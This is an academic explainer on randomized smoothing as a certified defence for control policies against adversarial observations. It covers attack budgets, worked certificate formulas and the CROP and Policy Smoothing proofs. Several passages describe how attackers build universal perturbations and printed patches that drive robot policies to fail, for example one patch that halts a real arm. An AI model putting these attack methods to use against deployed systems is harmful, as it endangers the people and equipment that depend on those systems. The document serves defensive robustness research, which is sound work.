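# Randomized Smoothing Against Adversarial Observations in Control: Guarantees, Multimodal Actions and Response Time

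## Background: attacks on observations and smoothing for classifiers

Randomized smoothing is a way to limit how much a small, malicious change to a model's input can alter its output. It runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and combines the results into one output. Computer scientists developed the method for image classifiers, where it comes with a mathematical guarantee, and later extended it to agents that act repeatedly on what they observe, such as game-playing programs, drones and robot arms.

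### The loop of observation and action

A robot arm can use a camera to move a soda can from one bin to another. The camera records an image, the observation, and a policy, usually a neural network, maps it to an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. The arm makes the movement and the camera records the next image, which depends on the previous action because the arm has moved and may have nudged the can. Engineers call this a closed loop. A classifier that labels photographs has no such loop, since its label for one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph.

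Most policies come from reinforcement learning or behaviour cloning. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the total reward, which is the sum of the rewards the agent collects in one episode (one run of the task). Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train the policy to imitate recorded demonstrations.

An adversarial observation is one that an attacker has altered slightly so that the policy acts badly. For example, an attacker who can tamper with a robot arm's video feed might add a faint pattern to each image. The arm may then close its gripper on empty air, even though the can it was reaching for hasn't moved.

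### Budgets and attackers

Any guarantee needs a limit on what the attacker may do. This is usually an attack budget, the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm. For images with colour values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/256 lets the attacker change every value by up to 0.0625. An ℓ2 budget caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a change of ℓ2 norm 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

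In a closed loop, the attack budget must also specify the period it covers. A per-step budget limits the change to each observation separately. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) instead limits the total change over an episode. If δ₁, δ₂, … are the changes at successive steps, the attacker must keep √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) within the budget. Over 400 steps, the attacker can change every observation by one twentieth of the budget, or use the entire budget on one observation and leave the rest unchanged. This freedom matters because some steps are more important than others. Kumar and colleagues point out that in the video game Pong, the agent's actions matter far more when the ball is close to the paddle than when it is moving away.

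Attackers also differ in how much they adapt to what they see. The simplest attacker chooses one change in advance and applies it to every observation. An adaptive attacker chooses each change after seeing the earlier observations and actions, so it can wait to attack until the gripper is about to close.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduced the standard formal model of attacks on observations, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, the probabilities p(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The adversarial version adds, for each state s, a set B(s) of states that the attacker may show to the agent in place of s. At each step the attacker picks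 some ŝ from B(s) and the policy chooses its action from ŝ, but the next state and the reward still depend on the true state s. The attacker has a separate limit at each step and chooses ŝ based only on the current state, so the model is narrower than that of Kumar and colleagues, whose adaptive attacker may use the whole history and divide its budget unevenly across steps.

A follow-up paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), used the model to build stronger attacks. When the agent's policy is fixed, the policy and the environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process for the attacker, whose "action" is the false state ŝ and whose reward is the agent's reward with its sign reversed. The attacker can therefore use reinforcement learning to find the worst attack, running the agent repeatedly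 without access to its gradients. On two simulated walking robots, earlier attacks had made the agent stop moving and earn less than a tenth of its normal reward. The learned attack made it run in the wrong direction and collect a large negative reward.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example without a neural network. An agent with an exactly computed optimal policy has to reach a target on a small grid while avoiding traps. An attacker who can shift the agent's apparent position by one cell can repeatedly send it into a trap. The weakness comes from the task, because neighbouring cells call for different actions and a policy that gives the same answer for both cannot be right in both. Smoothing cannot repair this. Memory may help, because a policy that takes earlier observations into account can sometimes detect that the current one is false. Zhang and colleagues found that recurrent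 networks, which have such memory, could be more robust under attack.

### How badly undefended policies fail

Attacks far simpler than an optimal one work against the policies now common in robotics. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested universal adversarial perturbations on cloned policies. A universal perturbation is a single image-sized pattern that the attacker computes beforehand and adds to every frame. To compute it, the researchers ran the policy over recorded demonstrations with the current pattern added and measured how the policy's training loss changed with each pixel. They then moved the pattern a small step in the direction that raised the loss and clipped every value to ±16/256. After many rounds, they fixed the pattern and did not adapt it during the attack.

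The tests used three simulated tasks: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a soda can between bins (Can) and fitting a square nut onto a rod (Square). The policies received 84×84-pixel images from a front camera and a wrist camera, and the attack altered both. Each entry below is the success rate without and then with the attack, averaged over 150 runs.

| Policy | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
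| Vanilla BC | 0.97 → 0.07 | 0.76 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.00 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.95 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.05 | 0.51 → 0.00 |
| Implicit BC | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.00 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 0.00 | 0.96 → 0.01 |
| VQ-BeT | 1.00 → 0.41 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.59 → 0.02 |

Vanilla BC predicts one action by regression. LSTM-GMM adds a memory and outputs a mixture of Gaussian distributions over actions. Implicit BC scores candidate actions and picks the best. Diffusion Policy starts with random noise and gradually denoises it into a short sequence of future actions. VQ-BeT predicts discrete codes that a decoder turns into actions.

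Kalra and colleagues interpret the table as evidence that implicit policies (Implicit BC and Diffusion Policy) resist attack better than explicit ones, and conjecture that this is because they select actions randomly. The evidence for this is weak. Implicit BC rarely solves Can or Square even without an attack, so its results on those tasks can't be used to judge robustness. Diffusion Policy's 0.47 on Lift has a standard deviation of 0.34 across three seeds, and all its attacked runs on Can failed despite its random sampling.

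A control experiment is more telling. Kalra and colleagues replaced the computed pattern with a random one of the same maximum size, and Diffusion Policy went on succeeding at 1.00 on Lift, 0.99 on Can and 0.96 on Square. The damage thus comes from the direction of the change. Nor does the attacker need the exact network. A pattern computed on one Diffusion Policy cut the success of separately trained ones to 0.00 on Can and 0.12 on Square, though it barely touched Lift (0.97). A pattern computed on Vanilla BC still brought Diffusion Policy down to 0.31 on Can. (The first version of the paper also included a test of smoothing, which the current version leaves out.)

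Other attackers place an object in the camera's view instead of altering the video feed. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, simulated a 25-centimetre printed square beneath the object the robot had to handle. The square cut the average success rate of FastWAM, a recent robot policy, from 95.5% to 32.5%, while a square with a random pattern cut it to 62.25%. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patterned ball that an attacker places in the workspace and optimizes using only the model's outputs. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a printed patch in the camera's view stopped a real Franka arm. The arm resumed when the experimenters removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

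Patches like these can fall outside the threat model. A patch that covers 20×20 pixels and shifts every colour value there by half the full range has an ℓ2 norm of about 17, far larger than the changes that smoothing normally covers. The universal pattern also has a large ℓ2 norm, about 9 for each camera if every colour value in an 84×84 image moves by 16/256. A change that looks faint to a person can therefore exceed an ℓ2 guarantee many times over.

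### Smoothing a classifier, step by step

The control experiment with random patterns suggests that a network may tolerate a good deal of random noise and still fail under a smaller change in a particular direction. Smoothing uses this tolerance for noise to guarantee robustness to changes in every direction.

Let f be any classifier, the base classifier, and x an image. The smoothed classifier g works as follows. Add Gaussian noise ε to x, with standard deviation σ (the noise level) in every coordinate, and let f classify the result. Some noisy copies will come out as "can", others perhaps as "cup". Then g(x) is the class that f returns with the highest probability over the noise:

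g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

In effect, g takes a vote among all possible noisy copies of the input. The noise is much larger than the attacks it guards against. For a 224×224 colour image and σ = 0.25, the noise typically has an ℓ2 norm of about 97, whereas the guarantees cover attacks with a norm of around 0.5 or 1.

Write pA for the probability of the winning class and pB for that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every altered image x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

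R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Suppose that f classifies 90% of the noisy copies of an input as "can" and 10% as "cup", with σ = 0.25. Then R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32, so no change to the input with an ℓ2 norm below 0.32 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The theorem holds for any f, including networks of any size or design.

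The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about distinguishing two probability distributions. When the attacker adds δ, the cloud of noisy copies keeps its shape, but its centre moves from x to x + δ. We know only that f returns the winning class on at least a fraction pA of the original cloud. In the worst case for the defender, the region where f returns "can" holds exactly that fraction of the original cloud and as little as possible of the shifted one. By the lemma, this region consists of the points where the ratio of the shifted cloud's density to the original cloud's density is below some threshold. For two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of δ, so the worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

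The calculation is then one-dimensional. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(pA) standard deviations from the old centre, and the attack moves the centre ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations towards it. The winning class therefore keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). The runner-up's probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ) by the same argument. In the example, an attack of norm 0.2 moves the centre by 0.8 standard deviations, so "can" keeps at least 68% of the vote and "cup" gets at most 32%. The guarantee ends at norm 0.32, where both bounds equal one half.

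No formula can certify a larger radius without more information about f, because for any change larger than R, there is some classifier with the same pA and pB whose smoothed answer flips. Real networks rarely match this worst case. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found a successful change within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the images, and within twice the radius for 53%. Their search may have missed smaller successful changes, so the true gap between the certified radius and the smallest change that flips the answer may be narrower than these figures suggest.

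### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first classifies a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, to guess the winning class. It then draws a fresh, much larger batch, whose size is the sample count N, and counts the votes for that class. Reusing the first batch would bias the estimate upward, because the class was chosen for winning in that batch and may have won partly by luck.

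The raw share of votes could overstate pA, so the certifier replaces it with a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which falls below the true probability with confidence 1 − α. This bound is the smallest pA at which a binomial count at least as high as the observed one would have probability α. For the runner-up, the certifier sets pB to its worst case, 1 − pA, and the radius reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), with the lower bound in place of pA. If the lower bound does not exceed one half, the certifier abstains. With 900 votes out of 1,000 and α = 0.001, the lower bound is about 0.87, and the radius in the example shrinks from 0.32 to about 0.28.

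Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. Suppose that all N copies agree. If the true probability is p, a unanimous vote has probability p^N, and setting this equal to α gives the lower bound p = α^(1/N). So no certificate can exceed

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)),

even for a classifier that gives the same answer to every input in existence. For N = 100,000 and α = 0.001 the ceiling is about 3.8σ. Ten times as many samples raise it only to about 4.3σ, and it sinks further at the small sample counts that a fast controller can afford. At σ = 0.25 and N = 100,000 the ceiling is about 0.95, which means that a certifier who wants a radius of 1.0 has to use more noise. More noise makes the images harder to classify.

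Noise reduces accuracy, as the original ImageNet results show. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images does badly on noisy ones. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was correct on 67% of unaltered test images, and both correct and certified against every change of ℓ2 norm below 0.5 on 49%. To certify a radius of 3.0, they needed σ = 1.00. The classifier was then correct on 44% of unaltered images, and both correct and certified at that radius on 12%. No other certified defence worked on ImageNet in 2019.

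These figures are now out of date. Later researchers used a second network, called a denoiser, to remove most of the added noise before classification, so that they could use an existing classifier without retraining it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for instance, combines a diffusion model with a pre-trained classifier that reaches 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, observe that the denoiser estimates the noise inaccurately, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. They retrain the classifier on the worst of these cases and claim the best certified accuracy so far on ImageNet. The theorem applies unchanged to all such systems, because the denoiser and classifier together can be treated as a single classifier f.

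### What changes in control

A classifier chooses from a list, so a guarantee can promise that its choice stays the same. Some policies also choose from a list, such as the joystick moves of a video game. The policies that Kalra and colleagues tested instead output seven continuous numbers for each action. Two noisy images will almost never produce exactly the same seven numbers, so the controller cannot simply pick the most common output. It has to combine the outputs in some other way, for example by averaging, and a guarantee can then at most limit how far the combined action moves.

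Errors also carry over from step to step. A wrong movement can knock the can over, and every later image will then show a fallen can, whereas a wrong label on one photograph doesn't affect the next. The proof above also fails in this loop, because it requires the attacked cloud of noisy inputs to be a shifted copy of the original. An adaptive attacker can choose the change at step two after observing what the noise did at step one. Kumar and colleagues show that the noisy observations of a whole episode then no longer form a shifted Gaussian cloud, so a guarantee for the episode needs a new argument.

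A controller also has little time to compute each action. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies. Predicting without a certificate, from 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds, which is still too slow for a robot arm that needs ten commands a second. The classifier also abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close to call with so few copies. An attacker can raise that share by pushing the vote towards a tie. Abstaining may be acceptable when classifying a photograph, but an arm halfway through a movement has to receive some command, and stopping it also has consequences.

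## Guaranteeing a single action when the choices are discrete

When a policy chooses from a short list of actions, the guarantee for classifiers applies almost unchanged. An agent that plays Pong has only a few joystick moves, and each can be treated as a class. The agent chooses the move that wins the vote over noisy copies of the screen, and Cohen's theorem gives the certified radius. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) certify game-playing agents with such a vote in *Breaking the Barrier*. An earlier method, CROP, instead averages the agent's estimates of how good each action is.

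### Averaging action values

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify agents trained by Q-learning. Such an agent has a network that estimates, for each action a in state s, the total reward it can expect if it takes a now and acts well afterwards. This estimate is the action value Q(s, a), and the agent takes the action with the highest one. Wu and colleagues average each action's value over noisy observations:

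Q̄(s, a) = the mean of Q(s + ε, a), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The smoothed policy takes the action with the highest Q̄, which can differ from the action that wins a vote among the noisy copies. Suppose that action A beats action B by 1 point on 60% of the noisy copies and loses by 10 points on the rest. A wins the vote even though B has the higher Q̄.

The guarantee rests on a limit to how fast Q̄ can change. Let Vmin and Vmax be the lowest and highest values that Q can take. When an attacker shifts the observation slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies still overlaps almost entirely with the old one, so an average over the cloud can't move far. Wu and colleagues prove that Q̄ changes by at most

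L = √(2/π) · (Vmax − Vmin)/σ

per unit of ℓ2 change in the observation. (In mathematical terms, Q̄ is Lipschitz continuous with constant L.) To reverse the order of the best action and the runner-up, an attacker has to close the gap between them by lowering one value and raising the other. No change smaller than the gap divided by 2L can do that.

A sharper version of the argument gives a larger radius. Rescale each smoothed value to lie between 0 and 1 by setting q = (Q̄ − Vmin)/(Vmax − Vmin). Then σΦ⁻¹(q) changes by no more than the norm of the attack. An attack of norm d can lower this score by at most d for the best action and raise it by at most d for the runner-up, so the order survives as long as 2d is less than the difference. With q₁ for the best action and q₂ for the runner-up, the certified radius is

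r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

This is Cohen's formula with rescaled values in place of probabilities. The radius scales with σ, but a larger σ also blurs the observations and tends to shrink the gap between q₁ and q₂, so the best noise level depends on the game and the network.

If two actions have smoothed values of 3 and −3, the possible values range from −10 to 10, and σ = 0.1, then the rescaled values are 0.65 and 0.35. Φ⁻¹ maps these to 0.385 and −0.385, so the radius is 0.05 × 0.77 ≈ 0.039. Using only the slope limit L would give a radius of 0.019.

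In practice the agent has to estimate Q̄ from N noisy copies, so Wu and colleagues subtract a margin of (Vmax − Vmin)√(ln(1/α)/2N) from the best value and add it to the second-best, where α is the accepted probability of error. With N = 100 and α = 0.05, the margin is 2.4 and the radius in the example falls from 0.039 to 0.007. With N = 10,000, it falls only to 0.035.

The range of action values matters just as much. Sun and colleagues, who devised this example, point out that with the same two values and N = 100, a range from −3.5 to 3.5 would give a radius of 0.086, twelve times as large. Nobody knows the true range of a neural network's outputs, so Wu and colleagues estimate it by running the agent and recording the action values it produces. They then clip every value to the estimated range before averaging, so the certificate holds for the policy that uses the clipped values, even if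 the estimate is too narrow. Sun and colleagues overlook this step when they object that too narrow an estimate would overstate the radius. However, too narrow a range makes two actions indistinguishable when both their values exceed Vmax. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) write the formula with separate limits for each step, which can be narrower than limits for the whole game.

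Voting avoids the problem, since a share of votes always lies between 0 and 1. If all 100 copies in the example favoured the first action, the sampling bound for classifiers would give a radius of about 0.19, whatever the range of the values.

Wu and colleagues' agent also differs from Cohen's classifier in that it never abstains. It takes the action with the highest estimated average even where it can certify nothing, so the machine always receives a command. This leaves a small gap in the guarantee. For an attack near the edge of the radius, the two true averages may be almost equal, so an agent that estimates them from a finite sample can pick the wrong action.

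### From actions to total reward

Wu and colleagues give two ways to bound total reward. One, CROP-GRE, smooths the whole episode at once. At each step, the agent draws a single noise vector and acts on the noisy observation, without averaging. Its total reward over H steps is a function of all H noise vectors placed end to end. If the attacker can change each observation by at most b, the combined change has a norm of at most b√H, and the whole episode can be treated like one long input to a classifier.

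From this they derive a bound on percentiles. Under attack, the p-th percentile of the total reward is at least as high as the p′-th percentile without attack, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − b√H/σ).

For an episode of 500 steps with b = 0.05 and σ = 1, the combined change is 1.12 standard deviations, so the median reward under attack is no lower than the 13th percentile of rewards in unattacked noisy episodes. Wu and colleagues also derive a bound on the mean, but they concede it is too loose to use. In this example, it would subtract 89% of the full range of possible rewards. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends reward certificates to expected utilities, which can give bad episodes more weight than a plain mean.

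The percentile bound weakens as episodes get longer. A certifier who samples 10,000 episodes cannot estimate percentiles below about 0.03 with 95% confidence. For 500 steps, this limits the largest attack that can be certified to roughly 0.15σ per step, and four times as many steps would halve that limit. The bound also assumes that the attacker fixes the changes in advance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it fails against an adaptive attacker, but Kumar and colleagues give a different proof for that case.

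CROP-LoRE, the other route, keeps the averaged policy and searches through everything an attacker could make it do. It first extends the radius to further actions. If the third-best action replaces the runner-up in the formula, the result is the budget below which an attacker can induce only the best two actions, and so on down the list. The search then runs as follows:

1. With a budget of zero, it plays the episode from a fixed starting state and records the total reward.
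2. At every step along the way, it stores each action not taken, together with the budget an attacker would need to induce it.
3. It raises the budget to the smallest stored value, returns to that step, takes the newly possible action and plays on to the end, following every branch that the current budget allows.
4. It records the lowest total reward found so far as the guarantee for that budget, and repeats from step 3.

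The output is a step function that gives the guaranteed reward for each budget. The search requires a deterministic environment that it can rewind, such as a simulator with a fixed random seed, so a real robot arm doesn't qualify. The result holds only for the starting state used in the search.

In exchange, the search covers adaptive attackers, because a per-step radius covers every change below a certain size, however the attacker chose it, and the search tree contains every sequence of actions that such changes can produce. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) write in *ReCePS* that the method of Wu and colleagues can handle only non-adaptive attackers, but this is true only of CROP-GRE.

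The tree grows quickly with the number of steps. If an attacker can choose between two actions at each step, there are about a million possible episodes of 20 steps and more than 10⁶⁰ of 200 steps. Wu and colleagues reuse results for states they have already explored, and they abandon a branch once its reward reaches the lowest total found so far, which is valid only if later rewards can't be negative. In the worst case, the search still grows exponentially. They ran it for 200 steps on Atari games, but for only 10 steps in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in Highway, a driving simulation, because an agent in these two tasks earns reward at almost every step. Some searches still took four to five days.

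The statistical confidence also shrinks as the tree grows. Each radius holds with probability 1 − α, and Wu and colleagues give the confidence of the whole search as (1 − α) raised to the number of states where an attack is possible. With their α of 0.05, the confidence is 36% for 20 such states and nearly zero for 200. They argue that attackers can usually disturb only a few steps, but their threat model allows attacks at every step. A smaller α would fix this, and the sampling margin grows only with √ln(1/α). For a million states, an overall error of 5% would need a margin about 2.4 times as wide.

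### Certified results

Wu and colleagues tested agents trained with up to nine methods on CartPole, Highway and two Atari games, Pong and Freeway, the latter a game in which the player guides a chicken across a road. They scaled the Atari pixel values to between 0 and 1, tried noise levels from 0.001 to 4.0, and used 10,000 noisy copies per decision. The per-action tests on Atari covered 500 steps.

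The two Atari games gave very different results. On Freeway, an agent trained with RadialRL, a method that minimizes the worst-case loss under small perturbations, reached a certified radius of 1.6 at σ = 1.0. Agents trained to keep their preferred action under small perturbations, as *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* proposes, exceeded 2.0 at σ = 4.0 without losing reward in unattacked play. An agent with standard training had small radii at every noise level and lost reward quickly as the noise increased. On Pong, most agents did best with σ between 0.01 and 0.03. At σ = 0.03 and 10,000 samples, the largest radius the formula can give is about 0.07, however clearly the agent prefers one action.

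Even the Freeway radii are visually small. Spreading a change of norm 1.6 evenly over a 210×160 colour screen moves each value by about 1.3 of 255 brightness levels.

The tree search gave guarantees on the Freeway score over 200 steps. For a budget of 1.2 per step, the RadialRL agent was guaranteed at least 2 points with σ = 0.75, but only 1 with σ = 1.0. For a budget of 1.5, the guarantee was 1 point with σ = 1.5 and none with σ = 4.0. An agent trained to keep its preferred action was guaranteed 3 points, but for a budget of 0.001, which allows almost no attack. On Pong, the search guaranteed a non-zero score only for low noise levels and a small range of budgets.

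Wu and colleagues also attacked the agents by taking ten small gradient steps at each observation. No agent scored below its guarantee. Over a wide range of budgets, the score under attack equalled the guarantee from the tree search, so no higher guarantee was possible there. In other cases, agents with the same score under attack had very different certificates. An agent may do well under one attack because it is robust or because the attack is weak, so the score alone is not enough to judge robustness.

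### What a per-step guarantee is worth

If the radius at every step of an episode exceeds the attacker's budget, no action changes, and in a deterministic environment the total reward stays the same. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for the expected reward of an optimal policy. Keeping the radius above the budget at every step is a demanding condition.

Suppose 499 of 500 steps in a Freeway episode are certified. At the remaining step, the attacker makes the chicken wait when it should walk. The chicken is now in a different place relative to the traffic, so every later screen differs from the one the certifier examined. The 499 radii still describe the original episode, which the agent has left. A figure such as "95% of steps certified" is therefore a poor guide to reward, because it leaves 25 of 500 steps uncertified and the attacker needs only one of them to move the agent off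 the certified path. Kumar and colleagues object to per-step certificates in general on these grounds, arguing that if the guarantee fails at even one step, the certificate for the total reward becomes either empty or impractical to compute. The tree search is an example of the impractical case.

A theorem in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* bounds the loss in expected reward by a constant times the largest change that an attacker can cause, in any state, in the policy's action probabilities. The change ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones. With a discount factor γ and a largest single reward of size Rmax, the constant is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]Rmax. For γ = 0.99 this is about 19,800 Rmax, but no policy can lose more than 200 Rmax, so the bound is informative only if the probabilities change by less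 than about 0.01. If a policy always takes its top action, the change is either 0 or 1, so the bound is uninformative if the attacker can change the action in even one state.

Per-step certificates can also be too strict, because they require the same action even when a different one would do no harm, for instance while the ball in Pong is flying away. An unchanged action may also be a bad one. A policy that presses the same button for every observation would get the largest radius that the sample count allows under a vote.

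Certifying during play removes part of the difficulty. The radius can be computed around the observed screen as well as the true one. If it is larger than the attacker's budget, the true screen lies within it and leads to the same action. An agent could therefore check each decision as it acts, even in states that no test episode visited. The check would show when the attack could not have changed the action, but not what to do otherwise. The check is also slow, since Wu and colleagues needed two to nine seconds to evaluate 10,000 noisy copies.

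Wu and colleagues see another use for per-step certificates, even without a guarantee for the whole episode. The radii show which states are fragile, so designers could concentrate training on those. In Pong, the radii follow a regular cycle. They are small while the ball travels towards the opponent, grow as it comes back, peak when the agent has to hit it, and drop sharply when the opponent misses and the ball disappears.

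This cycle supports the idea less well than it first appears to, because the radii are lowest when the agent's move hardly matters. Under the formula, a small gap between action values gives a small radius, and a small gap usually also means that the agent loses little by taking the second-best action. Training on those states would put effort where an attacker has little to gain. But the gap can also be small because the noise hides a detail that decides which action is right, such as whether the ball is just above or just below the paddle. The two averages are then close even though a wrong move would lose the point. A designer can distinguish these cases by comparing the action values with and without noise. If the gap is large on the clean observation and nearly vanishes under smoothing, the state deserves attention.

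## Guaranteeing the total reward of an episode

A guarantee that depends on every action staying unchanged fails once an attacker can change one. Policy Smoothing, a method by Kumar and colleagues, therefore bounds the total reward directly. An attacker may well change some of the agent's actions, but can lower the total reward only as far as that bound.

### One noisy observation per step

As in CROP-GRE, the agent draws one noise vector at each step and acts on the noisy observation, without averaging:

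smoothed policy(o) = π(o + ε), where π is the base policy and ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Each decision needs only one run of the network. In return, the same observation can lead to different actions on different occasions, and the total reward varies between episodes even when nobody attacks. The guarantee therefore concerns the distribution of the total reward. Suppose that the unattacked agent reaches some score with probability p. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under any attack whose total ℓ2 norm over the episode is at most B, it still reaches that score with probability at least

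Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For p = 0.95, this is about 0.87 at B = 0.5σ and 0.74 at B = σ.

The theorem also applies if the score is replaced with any yes-or-no event, such as whether a robot arm delivered the can. It holds for continuous actions, any network and partially observed environments. CROP-GRE derives the same expression, but only for an attacker who fixes every change in advance.

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues also covers an adaptive attacker, even one who knows the noise that the agent added at earlier steps. It does not apply if the attacker knows the noise that the agent is about to add, for example by predicting the output of the agent's random number generator.

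### How an adaptive attacker breaks the static proof

In an episode of two steps where each observation is a single number, the noise turns the pair of observations into a round Gaussian cloud in the plane. An attacker who fixes the changes to both observations in advance shifts the whole cloud in one direction, so the proof for classifiers applies.

An adaptive attacker can instead leave the first observation alone and watch the agent's action, which may reveal whether the first noise value was positive or negative. If it was positive, the attacker adds B to the second observation; otherwise it subtracts B. The right half of the cloud then moves up and the left half moves down. The cloud's average stays the same, but the cloud has split in two, so it is no longer a shifted copy of the original. The proof for classifiers uses a flat boundary between two round clouds, and no single flat boundary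 exists here.

### Why the bound survives

In this example, each half of the cloud has still moved by exactly B. If the agent reaches its score with probability 0.95 in both halves and B = σ, the worst case in each half is 0.74. The overall worst case is therefore also 0.74, the same as for an attacker that doesn't adapt.

It also gains nothing if the two halves differ. If the agent succeeds with probability 0.90 in one half and 1.00 in the other, the average is again 0.95, and the worst cases are 0.61 and 1.00, which average 0.81. The function Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) is convex in p, so an uneven split can only raise this worst-case average.

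Kumar and colleagues prove the result for any number of steps and call it the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma. The argument has four parts:

1. An attacker who acts at random is no stronger than one who doesn't. Among all the random choices it might make, at least one does as much damage as the average, and a deterministic attacker can always make that choice.
2. An attacker with budget left over at the last step can spend it there, which only lowers the worst-case probability.
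3. Once everything before some late step is fixed, the attacker's remaining budget is a known number. The overlap between two round Gaussian clouds depends on the distance between their centres and not on the direction, so the attacker's last two changes can be exchanged for one change of the same combined norm at the earlier of the two steps, without altering the worst case.
4. Repeating this exchange moves the whole budget back to the first coordinate of the first observation.

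At that point the attacker has seen no noise to adapt to, so the attack is an ordinary shift, and the one-dimensional calculation for classifiers gives the bound.

The lemma shows that no attack on any agent can push the probability lower than putting the entire perturbation into the first observation does against the worst possible agent in the worst possible environment. This isn't necessarily a good attack on a real agent. In Pong it would usually be a waste, since the ball is nowhere near the paddle at that point. Kumar and colleagues construct a worst-case agent and environment. The game lasts one step, and the agent takes the rewarded action only if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is below a threshold. An attacker who raises that coordinate by B reduces the probability of reward to exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). A better formula would therefore have to use more knowledge of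 the agent or the environment.

### The same bound from differential privacy

Differential privacy is a theory of how much a randomized computation reveals about a small change in its input. If a computation receives its input only with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, it reveals a change of norm r at a level of at most μ = r/σ. If it reads the input several times, each time with fresh noise, the levels combine as √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …), even when it uses the result of one reading to decide how to take the next.

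*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) applies this composition rule to an image classifier that works in two steps. First, a network uses a noisy copy of the image to compute a mask that covers the irrelevant parts. The classifier then receives the masked image with weaker noise, which is enough because the attacker can change each pixel only slightly and the mask leaves fewer pixels to change. By the rule, two steps with noise levels σ₁ and σ₂ give the same certified radius as a single step with noise level 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), so adapting the second step to the first does not reduce the radius. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. On photographs of faces, where the task was to detect whether the mouth was slightly open, certified accuracy at one radius rose from 45.0% to 79.3%.

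In this work the defender adapts while the image stays the same, and the experiments cover only image classification. But the composition rule also applies to a closed loop if the attacker has a fixed limit bₜ at each step t. Whatever has happened so far, the noisy observations with and without the attack come from Gaussians whose means are at most bₜ apart. The levels then combine to √(b₁² + b₂² + …)/σ, which is the B/σ in Kumar and colleagues' bound.

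The rule does not cover an attacker who decides during the episode how to divide a total budget, because the level at each step then depends on what happened before. Lyu and colleagues mention privacy odometers, which track such varying levels, as a way to extend their method to noise that varies with the input. For control, the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma already handles this kind of attacker.

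The rule also shows why a guarantee on total reward suits a single draw. If the agent evaluated N noisy copies of each observation, all of them would contain the attacker's change, and the combined level would be √N·B/σ. With N = 100 and the same p, the guarantee would cover a budget only one tenth as large. Averaging outputs over the copies may achieve a higher p, and it is probably far from the worst use of them. But the theorem holds for every possible use of the copies, so at a given p the guarantee is the same for averaging as for the worst use.

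### Decay with episode length

The total budget makes long episodes hard to certify. An attacker who changes every observation by 0.1σ uses a total budget of B = 0.1σ√T over T steps. For an agent that reaches its target score in 95% of unattacked episodes, the guarantee falls as follows:

| Steps T | Total budget B | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50σ | 0.87 |
| 100 | 1.00σ | 0.74 |
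| 200 | 1.41σ | 0.59 |
| 500 | 2.24σ | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 3.16σ | 0.065 |

A robot arm that receives ten commands a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds, so the guarantee is nearly useless even for a task that short.

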